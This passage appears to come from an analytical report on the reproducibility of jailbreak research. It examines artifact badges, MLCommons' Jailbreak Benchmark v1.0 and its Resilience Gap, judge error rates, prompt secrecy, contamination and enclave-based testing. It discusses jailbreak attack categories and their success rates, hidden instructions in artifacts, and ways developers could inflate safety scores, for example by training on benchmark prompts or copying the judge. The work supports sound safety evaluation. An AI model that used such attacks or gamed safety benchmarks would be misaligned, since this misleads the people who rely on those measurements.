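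Confidentiality also limits the use of such tools. ACM CCS forbids reviewers from uploading any part of a submission to a public AI service, so a committee with similar rules would need a private service or a model it runs itself. Jailbreak papers are harder still to check this way because their artifacts contain text written to defeat a model's safeguards. A model given this text might follow instructions hidden in it or refuse to continue. Heye and colleagues consider such manipulation a minor risk, since the code runs in isolation and experts review the results, but they had in mind rare misconduct, not papers about manipulating models.

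### Limits for jailbreak papers

A committee that reproduces an attack on a hosted model confirms only how the service behaved during the evaluation. On 11 March, USENIX announced its decisions on Reproduced badges for the first cycle of 2026. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0125-preview on 26 March, so if a paper had earned the badge with an attack on that snapshot, outsiders would have had 15 days to repeat the test.

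Final versions of first-cycle papers for 2027 are due on 14 January, the day OpenAI will shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots. If the committee again starts its optional checks after that deadline, evaluators will be unable to rerun attacks on these models through the ordinary API. Badges would be more informative if they showed the date of the check and the snapshot tested.

Disclosure rules can also make attacks harder to reproduce. IEEE S&P requires authors to report vulnerabilities to the affected companies by the rebuttal deadline, before the final decision on the paper. Artifact evaluation comes later, so a company may have blocked the attack by the time the committee tries it. Blocking the attack protects users, but the committee then cannot tell whether the original result was correct.

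A Reproduced badge may also be based on a small test, since IEEE S&P allows scaled-down versions of long experiments. If an attack has a published ASR of 60% and the committee tries it on 20 requests, the margin of error by Miller's method is about 21 points. The committee could easily get 45% or 75% even if the published figure is right.

The committee also normally uses the authors' own judge. If the judge counts every response without a refusal phrase as a success, the committee will reproduce the inflated ASR and still have grounds to award the badge.

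The exceptions for harmful material can cover the prompts that a later researcher needs. USENIX lets reviewers see them, but in 2026 it told the artifact committee not to keep any part of an artifact after the evaluation. Readers would then know that a few people had confirmed the result, but would not have the prompts to test it themselves. USENIX recommended that authors store sensitive files under restricted access in an archive such as Zenodo. This preserves the prompts, but it can leave the authors to decide who sees them, as at Icaro Lab.

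## The MLCommons benchmark: withheld prompts with access for reviewers

MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, has tried a more organised form of controlled access. In October 2026 it published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which measures how well language models withstand known jailbreaks. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret but stores them with the models' responses so that approved reviewers can check the results.

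### How the benchmark works

The starting prompts came from AILuminate's practice set of about 12,000. MLCommons ran these on 12 models and kept those that at least two answered unsafely, as evidence that the requests were harmful. In each of 11 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy, it then took the 75 of these that the most models had answered safely. Two people picked 24 from each 75, favouring short, clear requests that would be easy to rewrite in an attack, for a total of 264 prompts.

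MLCommons sent each prompt to eight open-weight models, first in its plain form and then as a jailbreak. It took twelve attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but left one attack out of the analysis because of a limitation in the judge.

The judge is a group of language models that rates each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures whether it gives practical help. In nine of the categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, but for privacy and sexual content, only the practical help scale counts.

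The headline figure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe responses without attacks (%) − safe responses under attack (%).

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks (234 of 2,112) to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The rise was largest for requests that models normally refuse most reliably. Unsafe responses to violent crime requests rose from 1.56% (3 of 192) to 16.67%. Role-play and template attacks worked best, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 35.7%, while encoding tricks and several other kinds of attack stayed below 15%.

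Version 0.5 of the benchmark had a gap of 19.8 points for text models. The lower figure in version 1.0 is not evidence that models have become safer, because MLCommons changed the models, prompts, attacks and judge. The new version is more open about the models, naming all eight, whereas MLCommons removed the models' names from the 0.5 report.

### Models that did better under attack

The gap was much larger for small models than for large ones. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally in the overall average, the five larger ones must average about zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning that a smaller share of their responses was unsafe for the jailbreaks than for the plain requests.

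With so few models, the grouping affects the results. MLCommons set the boundary between small and large models at 31 billion parameters and counted Gemma 4 31B as large. If MLCommons had counted it as small, the small group's mean gap would have dropped below 16 points.

MLCommons suggests several explanations for the negative gaps and says its results cannot distinguish between them. The models may be genuinely robust, or they may not have understood the rewritten requests. The judge may have failed to decode some disguised responses and marked them as safe. Or the models may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused regardless of the request's content.

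Models certainly do fail to understand some prompts. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) put harmful requests into four codes, including Morse, and seven of eight models complied less often with each code than with the uncoded requests. Most of the models could not follow the coded requests and often produced nonsense. But large models should be better at decoding than small ones, so failure to understand does not easily explain why only large models had negative gaps on the MLCommons benchmark.

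A simple way to test whether models were reacting to the style of the attacks would be to apply the same attacks to harmless requests and see whether the models still refused. MLCommons says it may in future study refusals triggered by style separately from those triggered by harmful content. Outsiders cannot run this test themselves because they do not have the attacks.

### What is public and what reviewers may see

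| Material | Public | For approved reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The categories, and the ASR of each category across all models | Which attacks MLCommons used, which prompts it applied them to, the final prompts and the code |
| Responses | None | All prompts and responses, with the human labels and the judge's scores |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | Its component models, instructions, decoding methods, thresholds and rules for combining verdicts |
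| Results | A grade and a Resilience Gap for each model, and results by hazard across all models | Each model's results by hazard and by attack category |

MLCommons withholds the detailed results for each model partly because they are not accurate enough. Each model answered only 24 plain requests per hazard, so one response changes the rate by about four percentage points. The judge also gives only yes-or-no verdicts, with no measure of confidence. MLCommons intends to publish these results once it can give margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects to keep publishing only figures that combine all the models.

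So far, the only outside access the paper describes is a review of the attack code by one MLCommons member organisation. Such a review can catch programming errors, but a member is not fully independent, and reading the code does not show whether the verdicts are correct. The paper also does not explain who qualifies as an approved reviewer, how to apply or how long a decision takes. Icaro Lab's terms for its poetry prompts are similarly vague.

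### The reasons for withholding prompts

MLCommons gives two reasons for keeping its prompts secret. Published prompts make misuse easier, especially with open-weight models. Developers can also train on published prompts, which raises a model's score without making it more robust.

The argument about misuse is weaker than it would be for new attacks, since MLCommons took all of its attacks from existing sources. But publishing the prompts would still save attackers the work of tuning them. For each attack, MLCommons tried a range of documented settings on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept the settings that succeeded most often.

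Training on test material, known as contamination, is a familiar problem elsewhere in AI. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems but none of ten recent ones. This suggests that it had memorised the older answers.

MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a rating system for benchmarks, as evidence that public benchmarks lose their value quickly. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used it to score 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on longevity. AILuminate scored 75 and the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, scored 52. The other 24 scored between 0 and 28.

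However, these scores reflect the precautions a benchmark takes, not how long it lasted. The raters listed ways in which benchmarks can fail, gave each a severity, and awarded points for precautions. For example, they rated the risk that developers can run a test as often as they like at a severity of 0.8. They assumed that restricting access cuts the likelihood of this failure from 1 to 0.3, so a benchmark that restricts access earns 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56 points. Keeping the test set and the judge private also earns points. Private benchmarks therefore score well largely by definition, and using the scores as evidence that secrecy works is circular.

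McGregor's team made one check against real results, using seven benchmarks where it could find out when a model first beat the human score. Models improved most slowly on ARC-AGI-Private, but the researchers say seven benchmarks are far too few to support a conclusion. ARC-AGI may also simply have been harder for models than the others. The team was also not neutral, since at least four of its members worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark.

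Systems can overfit to a benchmark even when its questions are secret, because competitors can learn from their scores which changes help. ARC-AGI's creators suspect that this happened with their hidden questions over about 10,000 test runs in four years. MLCommons (2026) has announced a system for refreshing AILuminate's prompts, partly to prevent this kind of overfitting.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the judge than for the prompts. A developer with a copy of the judge could build it into a product and block every response it flagged. The product would then get a perfect score, even if the judge had missed many harmful responses.

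### Having to trust the owner

Because MLCommons withholds the prompts, outsiders have to trust it. MLCommons openly describes the benchmark's weaknesses in its paper, but readers often cannot tell how much those weaknesses matter.

MLCommons compared the judge's verdicts with human labels and found that it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. A judge with these error rates would, on average, flag at least 37.9% of responses, however many were actually unsafe. Yet on the benchmark it flagged only 18.65%. Either its false-alarm rate was much lower there than on the labelled sample, or the paper describes the error rate incorrectly. The labelled sample may have contained a smaller share of plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The stored responses could help settle the question, but only approved reviewers can see them.

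This uncertainty affects the Resilience Gap. Suppose that 8% of responses are truly unsafe both with and without attacks, and that the judge misses 16.4% of them in both cases. If it wrongly flags 4% of safe responses to plain requests but 12% of safe responses to jailbreaks, which are harder to judge, the measured unsafe rates will be 10.4% without attacks and 17.7% with them, a gap of about seven points with no change in the models' behaviour. Judge error would be much harder pressed to explain the 21-point gap for the smaller models.

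MLCommons also discloses that one of its attacks used Qwen2.5-7B to write prompts, and that a compressed copy of that model was among the eight tested. It calculates that removing this attack would lower the model's unsafe rate R by at most (1 − R)/10, which is six points if R is 40%. But MLCommons also used Qwen2.5-7B as one of three models for choosing the other attacks' settings, and the calculation does not cover this. The 21-point average covers only three models, so a bias in one of them could matter.

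Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions private while publishing its design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures this. They point to the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. MLCommons follows much of this advice. However, outside specialists continually review the SAT, and the jailbreak benchmark has no comparable review yet.

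Outside review is particularly useful when a benchmark's developers have ties to the companies it tests. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are Google's, though nothing suggests that this influenced the results. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI, has explicit rules for such cases. Board members and staff with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it, sponsors get no access to unpublished questions, and an independent academic panel reviews the methods and the security of the data.

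MLCommons avoids most of the problem of changing models by testing only open-weight ones. However, it ran them through the hosting company Together AI and lost two of the ten it had selected when the company changed its catalogue. A permanent copy of a model is also of limited use to a team without the prompts. As with Icaro Lab's poems, a team that rebuilt the test with its own materials and got a different result could not tell why. JailbreakBench has the opposite problem, because its prompts are public but two of its original target models no longer exist.

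### Designs between open and secret

Some benchmarks restrict access to their prompts without hiding them completely. SORRY-Bench has 440 harmful requests and 20 rewritten versions of each. Users must accept a licence to download them, and PyRIT, a tool for testing AI systems, needs an access token to fetch them, according to its documentation. These requirements probably keep the prompts away from casual visitors and from programs that collect web pages as training data, but they do much less to stop a determined attacker or developer.

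The licence for the March 2025 edition of SORRY-Bench (2025) forbids training models for harmful purposes, but it seems to let a developer train a model to refuse the benchmark's requests, which would inflate the model's score. The licence also bans users from sharing the data and lets the owners demand its deletion at any time. A second team can get the prompts directly, but a researcher who has to delete them may no longer be able to document an old result.

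Xie and colleagues' judge is easier to check than MLCommons's. They trained a small model on human labels and released it. Like Chao's team, they chose an open-weight model partly for reproducibility. The judge's agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4o.

Another approach is to replace the prompts regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) applies existing attacks to 200 requests from HarmBench, tries the resulting prompts on four small open-weight models, and selects the 500 that jailbreak the most models. On ten other models, these prompts had an average ASR of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts chosen at random from the same pool.

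The team then generated a new set that shared no prompts with the first. The two sets ranked the ten models' safety in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.822 (identical rankings would give 1). Only four of the 45 pairs of models were in the opposite order. A benchmark's owner could therefore publish each set after replacing it, so that outsiders could check past results in full.

But new prompts made with the same attacks protect only against models that have memorised the old ones. Developers could use the same attacks to generate their own prompts and train on them. Publishing the retired prompts would still carry some risk of misuse.

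AILuminate has 24,000 prompts, divided into a practice set and an official set. MLCommons has released a tenth of the practice set publicly and provides the rest on request. It keeps the official set private and runs the official test itself. If a model does much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones, its developer has probably trained on the practice set.

Developers can practise on their own with a public judge such as Llama Guard. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, they can also take a trial test that uses the private judge and about half of the full set of prompts, but they may not publish the results under the MLCommons name. Trials help developers, but each one gives them another chance to adjust a model to the judge.

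This design does not yet fully protect the jailbreak benchmark, because the benchmark's starting prompts come from the practice set, which MLCommons encourages developers to use to improve their models. A model trained on that set might refuse the plain requests but still answer the rewritten ones, which would make its Resilience Gap look larger. MLCommons plans to switch to the official set in version 1.1.

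Newer technology lets evaluators test a company's private model without showing the company their prompts. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran unused AILuminate prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Previously, outside evaluators had to reveal their prompts to the company, or the company had to hand over its model (Google DeepMind, 2026). This time, the prompts and the model were both encrypted and sent to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that neither side could look inside. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that coordinated the test.

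Both sides approved the code in advance, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the responses, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how participants can verify that such an enclave is running the agreed program. A secure chip measures the software as it loads and signs the measurements with a key that nobody can extract.

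AVERI's test used ordinary safety prompts, but the same method could let an independent team repeat a jailbreak test with secret prompts on a company's model, if the company agreed and the benchmark's owner supplied the prompts. The signed measurements would show which program had run, but not whether the prompts were well chosen or the judge was accurate. Someone independent of the owner would still have to read the prompts and responses to check that.
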